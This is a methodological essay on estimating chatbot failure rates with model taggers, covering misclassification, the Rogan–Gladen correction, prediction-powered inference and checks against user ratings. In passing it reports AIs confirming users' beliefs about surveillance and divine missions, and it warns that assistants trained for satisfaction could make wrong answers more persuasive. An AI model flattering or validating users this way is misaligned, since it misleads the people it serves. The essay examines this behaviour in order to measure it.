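Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, calculate when the two kinds of mistake cancel out. In their example, a judge model accepts 90% of correct answers but also 30% of wrong ones. Its score is right only for a chatbot that answers correctly 75% of the time. It overstates the accuracy of chatbots below that level and understates the accuracy of those above it. When they simulated this judge on 1,000 answers, the ordinary 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true value, except at a few accuracy levels.

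### A rare failure in a million conversations

Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1% of one million conversations, so there are 1,000 real cases. The tagger has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, which is far better than anything in the agreement studies. It tags 900 of the real cases. It also tags 0.1% of the other 999,000 conversations, which adds 999 false alarms. With 1,899 conversations tagged in total, the measured rate is 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate.

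Only 47% of the tagger's tags are right (900 of 1,899). This share, called the *positive predictive value* or precision, depends on how common the failure is. If the same tagger were used for a failure present in 10% of conversations, 99% of its tags would be right, and the measured rate would be 9.1%, slightly too low.

*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list to tag hostile language towards the assistant in users' messages. The hate-speech category matched about 100 messages in a million. A language model then reviewed up to 80 matches per category and accepted only those in which the user, speaking in their own voice, directed the hostile words at the assistant. Only 1.3% of the reviewed hate-speech matches passed, which lowers the estimated rate to one or two in a million. The researchers call this category "essentially measurement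 noise" and don't interpret it. The word list did much better on jailbreak attempts, where 61 of 74 reviewed matches passed.

Classification errors can inflate the measured shares of common tags too. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, sorts conversations into asking, doing and expressing. Its classifier found 78% of the conversations that people had labelled as expressing, but only 35% of those it put in the category belonged there. In the checked sample, it therefore counted about 2.2 times as many expressing conversations as people did (0.78 / 0.35). The researchers fairly treat the published share as a "noisy upper bound", but a bound at twice the true value is of limited use to a reader.

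### Correcting the rate

A team that knows its tagger's error rates can undo the distortion. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for model judges by solving the equation above for p:

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

The top line is the reported rate minus the false-alarm rate. The bottom line is the gap between how often the tagger tags a real failure and how often it tags a good conversation. For the rare failure, this gives

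p = (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.001

That is the true prevalence of 0.1%. The correction works perfectly here because the example supplies the exact specificity. A real team has to estimate it, and very small mistakes matter:

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.211% |
| 99.95% | 0.156% |
| 99.9% (the true value) | 0.100% |
| 99.85% | 0.044% |
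| 99.8% | −0.011% |

The formula gives an impossible negative prevalence because a tagger with a specificity of 99.8% should have raised about 2,000 false alarms, more than the 1,899 tags it produced in total. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the specificity can therefore make the estimate meaningless. Sensitivity matters much less here, since assuming 80% instead of 90% raises the estimate only from 0.100% to 0.113%.

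### How many good conversations to check

To estimate specificity, the team has to find conversations without the failure and count how many of them the tagger wrongly tags. If the false-alarm rate is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in N such conversations is (1 − f)^N. When f is 0.1% and N is 3,000, this chance is about 5%, so a team that finds no false alarms can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1%.

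Broadwater and Broadwater apply the same formula to prompts that only occasionally produce unsafe answers. Their results show that a few safe answers are weak evidence that a prompt is safe. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, gave no unsafe answers to 4,923 prompts when they ran each one five times. When they ran each of these prompts another 150 times, 16% produced at least one unsafe answer.

Even if the tagger raised no false alarms on 3,000 good conversations, the prevalence in the example could still be anywhere from 0.10% to 0.21%. That result is also unlikely, because the tagger raises one false alarm per 1,000 good conversations. A check of this size would typically find three, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate between 0.02% and 0.29%. At the upper end of that range, the corrected prevalence is negative again, so this check alone wouldn't show that the failure ever happens.

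Checking a sample of the tags takes less work than estimating the tagger's specificity, and it still gives a reliable minimum for the prevalence. If people read a random 400 of the 1,899 tagged conversations and confirm the tags on 190 of them, the team can conclude that roughly 800 to 1,000 of all the tags are correct. This check doesn't show how many failures the tagger missed.

This kind of check would be especially useful for the severe ratings of Sharma and colleagues, although nobody on their team could read user data without permission. Severe reality distortion potential, at 0.076% of conversations, is about as rare as the failure in the example. False alarms therefore can't exceed 0.076% of all conversations, so the specificity must be at least 99.9%. But the specificity would be that high even if every severe rating were wrong.

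The screener passed about 105,000 of the 1.5 million conversations to Opus 4.5. If Opus had wrongly rated 0.5% of those as severe, about 525 of the roughly 1,140 severe ratings would be false. A comparison on 50 conversations is much too small to detect that error rate. Many of the ratings are surely right, because the summaries describe an AI telling users that their stories of surveillance and divine missions are true. The screener also dropped some relevant cases, which lowers the measured rate.

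The published confidence intervals account for sampling error but not for tagging errors. For actualised reality distortion, the interval is 0.045% to 0.052%. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. If half of those tags were false and the tagger missed no real cases, the figure would be 38,000.

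### False alarms look like invisible failures

When a tagger wrongly marks a good conversation as a failure, the user usually hasn't complained, so the false alarm counts as an invisible failure.

In a hypothetical set of 100,000 conversations, 15,000 contain a real failure, and users react to half of these. The tagger detects all 15,000 failures and classifies every complaint correctly, but it also tags 20% of the 85,000 good conversations as failures.

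| | Real failures | False alarms | Total tagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 7,500 | 0 | 7,500 |
| Invisible | 7,500 | 17,000 | 24,500 |
| All | 15,000 | 17,000 | 32,000 |

The tagger's labels put the share of failures that are invisible at 77% (24,500 of 32,000), but the true share is 50%. The tagger made mistakes only in judging whether an answer was good enough, but those mistakes distorted a measure of how users react.

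Missed failures can have the opposite effect, because a failure is easier to spot when the user complains. If the tagger caught all the visible failures but only 60% of the invisible ones, and raised as many false alarms as before, the measured figure would be 74%.

The reported share of invisible failures also rises when the chatbot improves. Suppose a new model reduces the real failures from 15,000 to 5,000, and users still react to half of them. The tagger wrongly tags 19,000 of the 95,000 good conversations as failures, and the reported share of invisible failures is 90%. A reader would wrongly conclude that users had become less willing to complain.

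The bias is weaker when real failures are common, which matters for WildChat, where Opus 4.6 tagged 79% of failures as invisible. Nobody has measured how often it raised false alarms there. If it caught every real failure but also tagged 20% of good conversations as invisible failures, about 9,400 of its tags would be false. Removing them would lower the failure rate from 63% to 53%, but the invisible share only from 79% to 75%. Nearly three quarters of the invisible tags would have to be false to bring that share down to 50%. False alarms alone are therefore unlikely to overturn the finding that most failures in that sample drew no complaint.

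A team can measure this bias by checking random samples of its visible and invisible tags separately. In the illustration, people would confirm all the visible tags but only 31% of the invisible ones.

### Errors that differ between groups

Many broad patterns are comparisons, such as those between subjects, months or models, and the defence is stronger for these. If the tagger has the same sensitivity and specificity in both groups, the reported difference equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, J is 0.75, so a true difference of four percentage points is reported as three. The reported difference is too small but has the right sign, and a larger sample makes it easier to distinguish from chance.

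If a tagger's error rates differ between two groups of conversations, the measured failure rates can differ even when the true rates are the same. Suppose 10% of conversations fail in each group, and the tagger catches 80% of failures in both. If it wrongly tags 5% of good conversations in the first group and 10% in the second, the measured failure rates will be 12.5% and 17%. Tagging more conversations would only make people more confident in this false difference.

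This happened with the interviews that asked Rohingya refugee parents and their Bangladeshi hosts about their hopes for their eldest child. The sociologists coded 789 of the transcripts, one question and answer at a time. Ashwin and colleagues then gave three language models written instructions and four worked examples for each code, and asked them to explain their decisions. ChatGPT, the best of the three, matched the sociologists on 91% of decisions. That figure overstates how well it coded, because most codes rarely apply. Small classifiers trained on the sociologists' codes reached 97%.

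The language models applied most codes too often, and they overused some much more than others. Parents mentioned secular aspirations about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in ChatGPT's.

Ashwin and colleagues detected the uneven errors by predicting them from facts about the family, such as refugee status, income and the child's sex, which wouldn't work if the errors were random. The code for low educational ambition shows the effect on a finding:

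| Who expresses low educational ambition more often? | Sociologists' codes | ChatGPT's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Refugees or hosts | Refugees (significant) | Hosts (not significant) |
| Parents of eldest sons or of eldest daughters | Daughters (not significant) | Sons (significant) |

A researcher using only ChatGPT's codes would have reported that these parents had lower educational ambitions for their sons. When the small classifiers extended the sociologists' coding to more interviews, the result was weak evidence that the parents' ambitions were higher.

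The models in that version were GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, and they worked from machine translations of the interviews. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes, but it could still make more of them for some groups than for others, and a researcher needs human codes to check for this. In the peer-reviewed 2025 version, Ashwin and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that a researcher who needs those codes anyway may do better to train a small classifier on them.

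The length of a conversation can have a similar effect in chat logs. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes classifiers for emotional cues that usually marked a whole conversation if any message or exchange triggered them. If such a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages, it wrongly marks 2% of conversations with two messages but 26% of those with thirty. Heavier users tended to have longer conversations. Adjusting for length lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat relative to other users' scores, but the overall pattern remained.

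A measured failure rate can rise from one month to the next even if the chatbot is no worse. For example, if people start having longer conversations in June, a tagger that checks each turn for problems has more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Comparing two models

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly judging errors can distort a comparison between models. Two judge models marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. The table gives each method's estimate of Gemma's lead.

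| Gemma's lead in biology, in percentage points | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, with a checked sample for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. The Rogan–Gladen correction made the error worse when it used one set of error rates for both models, because both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. For the judge Mistral Large, J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The correction divides by J, so a small J greatly magnifies any error in the assumed rates. With separate error rates for each model, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63 to +53 points,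 too wide to be useful. Only PPI++, which the next section explains, put the right model ahead, but it exaggerated the lead.

Biology was chosen as a hard case. The judges did better in mathematics, and their error rates differed less between the two models. The true difference between Gemma and Qwen in mathematics was only 0.3 points, but the raw scores put Gemma about four points behind, with an interval that again excluded zero.

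Fiedler recommends that anyone comparing models, as Potts and Sudhof did with old and new chatbots, report the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether the scores are raw or corrected. If J is low or differs a lot between the models, researchers should make a weaker claim rather than try other corrections until one gives the result they want.

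### Combining many tags with a checked sample

*Prediction-powered inference*, introduced in 2023, corrects a measured failure rate without separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. The tagger tags every conversation, and people label a random sample of them. Researchers subtract the tagger's rate in the sample from the rate in the human labels, then add the difference to the tagger's overall rate.

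In the illustration about invisible failures, the tagger's failure rate is 32%. Suppose people check 1,000 random conversations and find failures in 150, while the tagger tagged 320 of the same 1,000 as failures. The difference is −17 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 15%. As long as the sample is random, it doesn't matter why the tagger made errors or which users they affected.

The 95% margin of error is about ±2.3 points. The human labels alone would have given 15% with a margin of ±2.2, so the other 99,000 tags did not make the estimate more precise. PPI++, a refinement of the method, gives the tags less weight when they are poor and reduces the margin to about ±1.7. With a much better tagger (sensitivity 95%, specificity 98%), the margin would be about ±0.9. Without a tagger, people would have to label more than 5,000 conversations to reach the same margin.

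Lee and colleagues examine when the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a better estimate than using the same number of human labels to estimate the rate directly. If the judge model's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% for the correction to be better, even with unlimited tags and a true rate of 50%. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

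They prefer Rogan–Gladen because a team can check one set of conversations and reuse the error rates when the prevalence changes, whereas prediction-powered inference becomes biased if failures are more common in the checked sample than in the new conversations. Their argument is correct if the tagger's behaviour depends only on whether a conversation contains a real failure. Fiedler's biology results show what can happen when that assumption is wrong, and the assumption is doubtful for failure tags. Crude failures are easier to catch than subtle ones, and a better chatbot probably makes fewer crude ones, so the tagger's sensitivity will fall. Checking a new random sample for each model or period takes more work but avoids the need for the assumption.

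A random sample is of little use for a rare failure, since 1,000 conversations would contain about one real case at a prevalence of 0.1%. *Design-based supervised learning* lets people check some kinds of conversation more often than others, as long as the team sets and records each conversation's chance of being selected. A checked conversation that had a 1 in 500 chance of selection then counts as 500 conversations. The method also works for analyses that relate tags to other facts, such as the comparison between refugees and hosts.

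For the rare failure, a team might check 500 of the 1,899 tagged conversations and 2,000 of the 998,101 untagged ones. It would confirm about 237 of the 500 tags, which implies about 900 real failures among all the tagged conversations. It would probably find no missed failures in the untagged sample, but a single one would add 499 to the estimate. If it found none, there could still be up to about 1,500 among all the untagged conversations. The team could improve the estimate by using a looser version of the prompt to pick out borderline conversations and checking more of those, since they are likely to include most of the missed failures.

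A checked sample also makes the result depend less on the choice of model and prompt. In the interview study, different models gave different answers about the same families. Without the sociologists' codes, researchers could not have known which answers to trust, and could easily have chosen the model with the most interesting result. Similarly, the two models that read the raw WildChat transcripts differed by more than 40 percentage points on how common walkaways were. If people labelled a random 1,000 of those transcripts and the team used the labels to correct both models' rates, the two rates should end up within a few points of each other.

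### When the checkers label the wrong thing

All these methods estimate the rate that the human checkers would have found if they had labelled every conversation. Lee and colleagues say that they treat human evaluation as the ground truth. If the checkers make mistakes, the correction reproduces them. Suppose a failure occurs in 0.1% of conversations, and the checkers catch every case but also wrongly mark 1% of the conversations without it. The corrected rate will then be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, however many conversations they check.

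The problem is harder to see when checkers carefully apply a definition that doesn't fit the construct. In the speed-dating study that Pita discusses, correcting ChatGPT's ratings would have brought them closer to those of people who shared its mistaken idea of flirting.

Suppose the checkers apply the shoe buyer's tag, "misinformed user", whenever someone thanks the chatbot for a wrong answer. This happens in 8% of conversations, but half of these users never believed the answer. Prediction-powered inference will give a rate of 8%, and more checking will only narrow the interval around that figure. If the team instead phoned 100 of these users at random and 50 said they had believed the answer, it could estimate that users both believed a wrong answer and said thanks in between 3.2% and 4.8% of conversations.

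## Comparing tags with what users did and said

Phoning users gives the team a record from outside the log. If a category matters, it should predict such records. For example, users tagged as misinformed should send their shoes back too late more often than other users, which the team can check in the shop's records.

To use such a record as a criterion, the team has to predict the direction of its relationship with the tag before looking at the data. A misinformed shoe buyer is more likely to miss her deadline, but she has no reason to dislike the chatbot, so a good rating from her is no evidence against the tag.

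### What each criterion misses

| Criterion | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How the user felt when she clicked | Errors she didn't notice, and everyone who doesn't rate |
| Rephrasing or correction | She noticed that something was off | Users who don't notice, or who notice and say nothing |
| Abandonment | She stopped writing | Whether she gave up or had what she needed |
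| Return or longer use | She kept using the chatbot | Whether it helped her or she had come to depend on it |
| Task result | The code ran, or the refund arrived | Tasks without a checkable result, and what she believed |
| Later regret | Her judgement once she knew the consequences | People who never find out, and people nobody asks |

By most of these measures, the shoe conversation went well. The buyer didn't rephrase her question, would probably click thumbs-up, and may return next week with another question. Only the refund or a later phone call would reveal the problem.

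Ratings are also hard to interpret because some people give them more readily than others. *Working with AI* (2025), which uses thumbs ratings from Microsoft's Copilot, notes that people who do certain kinds of task may be more critical. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o-mini judge whether the AI had completed each user's task. This covers users who never give ratings, but it replaces the user's verdict with another tag, so it can't serve as a criterion for other tags.

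Completion tags are also unreliable. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two people judged whether the AI had completed the user's task and agreed on only 62% of conversations (kappa 0.25). The language model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. The sample over-represented the rarer labels, and after reweighting, the researchers estimated agreement of 72% and 81%. When they read WildChat conversations that the model had marked incomplete, they found that many contained no task, such as one in which the user said only "Hi". They therefore treated completion as a rough sign of whether the user had a concrete task.

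Even if every user rated the chatbot, the ratings might not measure how well it did. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) reports that users' evaluations reflect their expectations more than the model's performance, although the study's performance scores came from GPT-5 marking people's finished work against a rubric.

Rephrasing and corrections are in the log, but a person or model still has to identify them, so they are less objective than they seem. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) uses a language model to find them. When the model labeled every user turn in a conversation by type of feedback, a better prompt more than doubled its accuracy. A complaint rate measured this way therefore depends on the prompt, as a failure rate does.

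A longer conversation isn't necessarily a better one. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) coded individual messages and compared the codes with the number of messages that followed. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. A company that measured success by length would therefore count these conversations among its best. The analysis controlled for each message's relative position in the conversation. At a given relative position, the number of messages remaining depends only on the conversation's total length, so the result mainly shows that romantic messages occur in long conversations, and doesn't establish whether they made those conversations longer.

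### Regressing satisfaction on what happened

Researchers had this problem with telephone systems long before chatbots. In the 1990s, two train timetable systems confirmed callers' requests in different ways. One asked "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?" and waited for a yes or no. The other included the city in its next question, and the caller had to object if it was wrong. The first succeeded more often but took about twice as long, and nobody could say whether success or speed mattered more.

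In 1997, Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed letting users' satisfaction decide. Their model is

performance = α × N(κ) − Σ wᵢ × N(cᵢ)

Here κ measures task success as the kappa agreement between the information that the caller and the system exchanged and the information they were supposed to exchange. Each cᵢ is a cost, such as the number of turns or of repairs after a misunderstanding. N normalizes each measure to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The weights α and wᵢ come from a linear regression fitted to callers' satisfaction ratings. In Walker and colleagues' invented example, the slower system has a κ of 0.78 and the faster one 0.56, and the weights determine whether the higher κ outweighs the extra turns.

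The same regression can test a failure tag. If users are equally satisfied with tagged and untagged conversations after accounting for the regression's other variables, the tag adds nothing to a prediction of satisfaction. This counts against the tag only if the failure should have annoyed users.

Success and costs may not explain satisfaction well, though. In *PARADISE-style Evaluation of a Human-Human Library Corpus*, Passonneau, Alvarado and colleagues applied the method to people talking to librarians and found that these measures alone predicted satisfaction poorly. One of the better predictors was how often the speakers talked over each other when they weren't discussing the task, presumably because this reflected rapport.

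*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2023) introduced ABC-Eval, a method that tags behaviour instead of counting turns. Annotators answer a yes-or-no question about each chatbot reply, such as whether it states an incorrect fact or contradicts an earlier reply. The full procedure has 16 labels, and the researchers kept only those that passed a validation study. They used 400 conversations between university students and four chatbots. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) later tested whether language models could do the tagging, concentrating on the nine behaviours that Finch and colleagues had found most informative about conversation quality.

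ABC-Eval's designers began with more labels than they needed and dropped some after comparing them with other evidence. This order of work is useful for anyone building a failure scheme. The eight WildChat archetypes have not been tested this way, so we don't know whether a drift makes a conversation worse for the user than a silent mismatch, or whether either one bothers the user.

### Satisfied with the wrong answer

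A recent study using PARADISE shows how much satisfaction can differ from accuracy. Pourghasemi Fatideh, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Satisfaction in Multi-Turn LLM Dialogues for NFR Assessment*, had programmers use GitHub's Copilot to check a medical records system against requirements drawn from HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Copilot's answer for each requirement covered how fully the system met it, why, and where the relevant code was. Two experts had already worked out their own answers.

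Between 91% and 94% of the programmers' ratings agreed with Copilot. But Copilot's F1 score against the experts' answers was only 0.38 on how far the system met each requirement, and 0.20 on where the code was. (The 0.20 looks too high, because F1 can't be above the average of precision and recall, which were 0.15 and 0.14. The numbers may cover different sets of answers.) For a requirement about procedures for creating passwords, Copilot pointed to the code for resetting them, and the programmer strongly agreed.

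That programmer had fallen into something very like the confidence trap. If a tagger had flagged the conversation, the tag would have been correct, but a team checking it against ratings would have counted it as a false alarm.

In a regression on 32 conversations, three of 21 possible predictors of satisfaction remained. Users were less satisfied when replies were longer and when more turns contained what Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues call "given data", and more satisfied when the assistant took the initiative. The researchers conclude that dumping information lowers satisfaction. But the number of "given data" turns correlated at 0.98 with the total number of turns, so they can't separate the effect of dumping information from the effect of a long conversation.

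Task success wasn't among the three remaining predictors, and the researchers stress that being right did not predict satisfaction. With only 32 conversations, this is weak evidence that correctness doesn't matter to users. Task success was the last predictor they dropped, with a p-value of 0.13. It also isn't clear what the variable measured, because its values ran up to 1.8 and a kappa can't exceed 1. The ratings of wrong answers are more convincing evidence. Pourghasemi Fatideh and colleagues also warn against training an assistant to maximise predicted satisfaction, because it might learn to make wrong answers more persuasive.

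### Thumbs-up for disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues compared some of their tags with users' own ratings. They ran the disempowerment tagger on more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the average for the whole set. This was true of all three kinds of potential and consistent across subject areas.

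This result would count heavily against a tag for annoying answers, but not against disempowerment potential, which doesn't imply that the user is dissatisfied. In the typical case of reality distortion, a user looks for confirmation of what he already suspects and the AI gives it to him, so he has good reason to be pleased. So does someone who asks whether her boyfriend is a narcissist and gets a confident yes.

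Positive ratings add little support to a theory that is compatible with pleased users. A tagger that simply picked out warm, agreeable conversations would also find a lot of thumbs-up. The ratings do rule out the possibility that users generally notice disempowerment potential and dislike it. Sharma and colleagues make roughly this claim, and add that nobody knows how the same users would have rated a less disempowering reply.

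The ratings are more informative about actualised disempowerment. Conversations with signs of actualised reality distortion again had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was much lower for those with signs of actualised action distortion and for the few with actualised value judgement distortion. This fits the theory well, since people who still believe what the AI told them are content, unlike people who sent a message and regretted it.

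This contrast arises partly because regret is one of the main markers used to define actualised action distortion, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is likely to click thumbs-down. The low ratings therefore suggest that the tagger recognises regret. This is useful evidence because the earlier check used only a handful of examples. The ratings don't show that the message went against the user's values, since she may regret it only because her ex-boyfriend blocked her.

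These results apply only to conversations that users rated. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential also rose over the year, sharply around June 2025. One explanation Sharma and colleagues offer is that as models improved, fewer people gave feedback to complain about basic mistakes, so personal conversations made up more of the rated ones. If so, the share could rise among rated conversations without changing among unrated ones.

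### When one tagger supplies both sides

Sharma and colleagues also compared disempowerment potential with the four amplifying factors (authority projection, attachment, reliance and vulnerability). Conversations with more severe factors more often had moderate or severe potential, with a few exceptions. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential, the share with signs of actualised disempowerment also rose with the severity of each factor, and authority projection and attachment had the largest associations. The researchers take this as support for using the factors as warning signs.

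Claude Opus 4.5 rated the factors, the potential and the signs of actual harm, all from the same transcript, so some of the association is likely to be common-method variance. The association would be strong support if the factors had come from a questionnaire. An invented example shows how large common-method variance can be.

Tagging errors can make two problems look related even when neither occurs. Suppose a tagger labels 1,000 conversations in which no user is vulnerable and no reply distorts a user's view of reality. In 100 of them, the emotional tone makes false alarms more likely, and the tagger wrongly finds vulnerability 30% of the time and distortion 30% of the time. In the other 900, it makes each mistake 1% of the time. The two errors are independent within each group. The tagger would label 39 users as vulnerable and find distortion in about nine of their conversations (23%),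 compared with about 30 of the other 961 (3%). Users tagged as vulnerable would therefore seem more than seven times as likely to have their view of reality distorted.

Length can have the same effect, because long conversations will tend to score higher on every scale. The summaries of severe cases often describe 50 or 100 exchanges.

The real tagger surely detects some vulnerability, and people in crisis are plausibly easier to mislead. The association is also useful for choosing which conversations to study more closely, whatever its cause. But to show that vulnerability makes distortion more likely, researchers would have to measure vulnerability separately, for example by asking users about their lives before they start chatting. A cheaper check would be to have one model rate vulnerability from the user's first message and another rate distortion from the AI's replies, then compare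 only conversations of similar length.

### The paradox of fluency

*A paradox of AI fluency* relies much more on such comparisons. Potts and Sudhof asked whether people who are good at using AI get more out of it. They sampled about 1,000 English conversations a month from WildChat-4.8M, a larger version of the collection that runs to mid-2025. After they removed two unusual groups, 20,969 conversations remained.

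Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the user's fluency in each conversation as minimal, low, moderate or high. It looked for 17 behaviours that suggest fluency, such as refining a request over several turns, and seven that suggest the opposite, such as accepting answers passively. The failure tags came from the two-stage procedure of the earlier WildChat study.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
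| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Share of those failures that are invisible | 86% | 22% |
| Average complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| User works with the AI instead of just delegating | Under 1% | 93% |

Paradoxically, the most fluent users have the most failures. Potts and Sudhof explain that these users attempt harder tasks and push back when something goes wrong, which makes their failures visible and easier to fix. They advise people to engage actively with AI and companies to design products that encourage this.

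Invisible failures are less common in conversations with high fluency. They occur in about 14% of all such conversations (22% of the 64% that contain a failure), compared with 21% of those with minimal fluency (86% of the 24% that contain one). Fluent users therefore have more failures overall only because they have more failures that they reacted to, at least in part.

Potts and Sudhof fitted two regression models to support the claim that fluency helps, one predicting whether a conversation succeeds and the other whether a failure is visible. The coefficients are changes in log-odds, so a positive coefficient means the outcome becomes more likely as the predictor rises.

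| Predictor | Success | Failure is visible |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, from 1 to 4 | +0.111 | +0.691 |
| Number of turns | −0.236 | +0.131 |
| Complexity of the task, from 1 to 5 | −0.517 | −0.463 |
| Number of fluent behaviours | −0.005 (not significant) | +0.071 (not significant) |

Going from minimal to high fluency multiplies the odds of success by about 1.4 when everything else stays the same. This would raise a 67% chance of success to 74%. The same change multiplies the odds of visibility by about eight.

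### What one complaint does to the tags

Suppose the shoe buyer had written "That's wrong, the shop says 14 days. Check again" instead of "Great, thanks!". She would look more fluent because she questioned the answer, and the failure would change from invisible to visible because she reacted to it. The tagger would also be more likely to detect the failure, since a user's correction is one of its signals. Her reply alone would move all three measures in the direction that Potts and Sudhof report, even though the chatbot's answer would be just as wrong.

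The variables in both studies come from very few sources:

| Variable | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Disempowerment potential, amplifying factors and signs of actual harm | Claude Opus 4.5, from the transcript |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The user |
| Fluency and complexity | Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the transcript |
| Failure and visibility | Three models that read the transcript, then Claude Opus 4.6 |
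| Success | No failure tag |
| Number of turns | The log |

Tagging fluency and failure with different models removes some of the quirks that a single model would bring to both. The shoe buyer's complaint can still affect both tags, because every model reads it.

A hypothetical example can show how much of the paradox this could produce. Fluent users and novices each have 1,000 conversations, 400 of which contain a real failure. Fluent users object to 75% of their failures and novices to 10%. The tagger finds 95% of the failures that users object to but only half of the rest, and it raises no false alarms.

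| | Fluent users | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 400 | 400 |
| Tagged visible failures | 285 | 38 |
| Tagged invisible failures | 50 | 180 |
| Measured failure rate | 34% | 22% |
| Invisible share of tagged failures | 15% | 83% |

In the example, the invisible shares are close to the published ones, and fluent users seem to fail more often although the true rates are equal. The example doesn't reproduce the full gap between 24% and 64%, so harder tasks probably explain some of that gap.

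Conversations with a single user message may also distort the visibility result. A failure can't be visible in them, and the user can hardly show that she refines her requests. The regression controls for the number of turns, but it assumes that each extra turn changes the log-odds by the same amount. It can't represent a jump from impossible at one message to quite likely at two, so the fluency coefficient may absorb some of that jump. Potts and Sudhof could check this by leaving out the single-message conversations.

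Without adjustments, 76% of conversations with minimal fluency succeed, compared with 36% of those with high fluency. The success model supports the paper's claim only after adjusting for complexity and length, which gives fluency a small positive coefficient. Both adjustments are doubtful. Sonnet 4.5 judged complexity from the whole transcript, so a simple task that went badly for 20 turns may have looked complex.

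Conversation length is partly a result of failure. A fluent user may write ten messages because she is exploring an idea, while a novice who writes ten has probably run into trouble. If we compare only ten-message conversations, the fluent users will seem more successful even if their skill had no effect on the outcome. The fourth predictor makes the coefficient even harder to interpret, because the model compares users with different fluency ratings who showed the same number of fluent behaviours.

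The study also counts a conversation as a success if it has no failure tag. A conversation in which someone types only "Hi" and gets a greeting back would then probably count as a success, although the completion tagger in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* marked such conversations as incomplete. Novices may have few failures partly because many of their conversations contain nothing that could fail. Potts and Sudhof report that fluent users' successful conversations involve harder tasks than novices' successful conversations. But this would happen even if both groups succeeded equally often at every level of difficulty, as long as fluent users attempted more of the hard tasks.

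If a company looks for failures by counting complaints, it will mostly find those of engaged users, and passive users' conversations will look better than they are. This holds even if "fluent" means little more than "pushes back". It is also quite believable that fluent users bring harder tasks, although the same model rated both fluency and difficulty. The study doesn't establish that pushing back leads to better results, which is the claim behind the advice to users and product designers.

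A better test would measure fluency before the outcome could affect it, perhaps from a short questionnaire or the person's earlier conversations. It would also judge the outcome using evidence from outside the transcript. For programming tasks, the team could run the code against tests that the user never saw. For other tasks, it could ask people a few days later whether they had used the answer and whether it was right.

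Researchers could keep their measures more separate even without new data. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of when users check what a chatbot tells them, codes features of each reply, such as links, from the text and saved data. A language model labels the user's next message, and a larger one identifies the topic from the first message alone. A user's complaint therefore cannot change how the study describes the preceding reply. The separation is still incomplete, because the model that labels the next message is also given the chatbot's reply.

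### One prompt and one game

The two groups that Potts and Sudhof removed show that a few users can shift figures meant to describe people in general. The first consists of 4,335 conversations based on a prompt for Midjourney, an image generator, that went viral in 2023. Sonnet 4.5 rated fluency as moderate in 98% of them and gave 81% a complexity score of 3. Removing these conversations eliminates most of the apparent decline over time in the share of moderately fluent users.

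The other group has 1,654 conversations that begin by telling the AI that it is called Zexy and is chatting in a group for Blockman Go, an online game. Each seems to involve several people, and Potts and Sudhof suspect that someone was using the free service to run a bot. Most have minimal fluency, and nearly all have the lowest complexity score. They all date from the spring and summer of 2025, when minimal fluency rises steeply, but the rise is much gentler without them.

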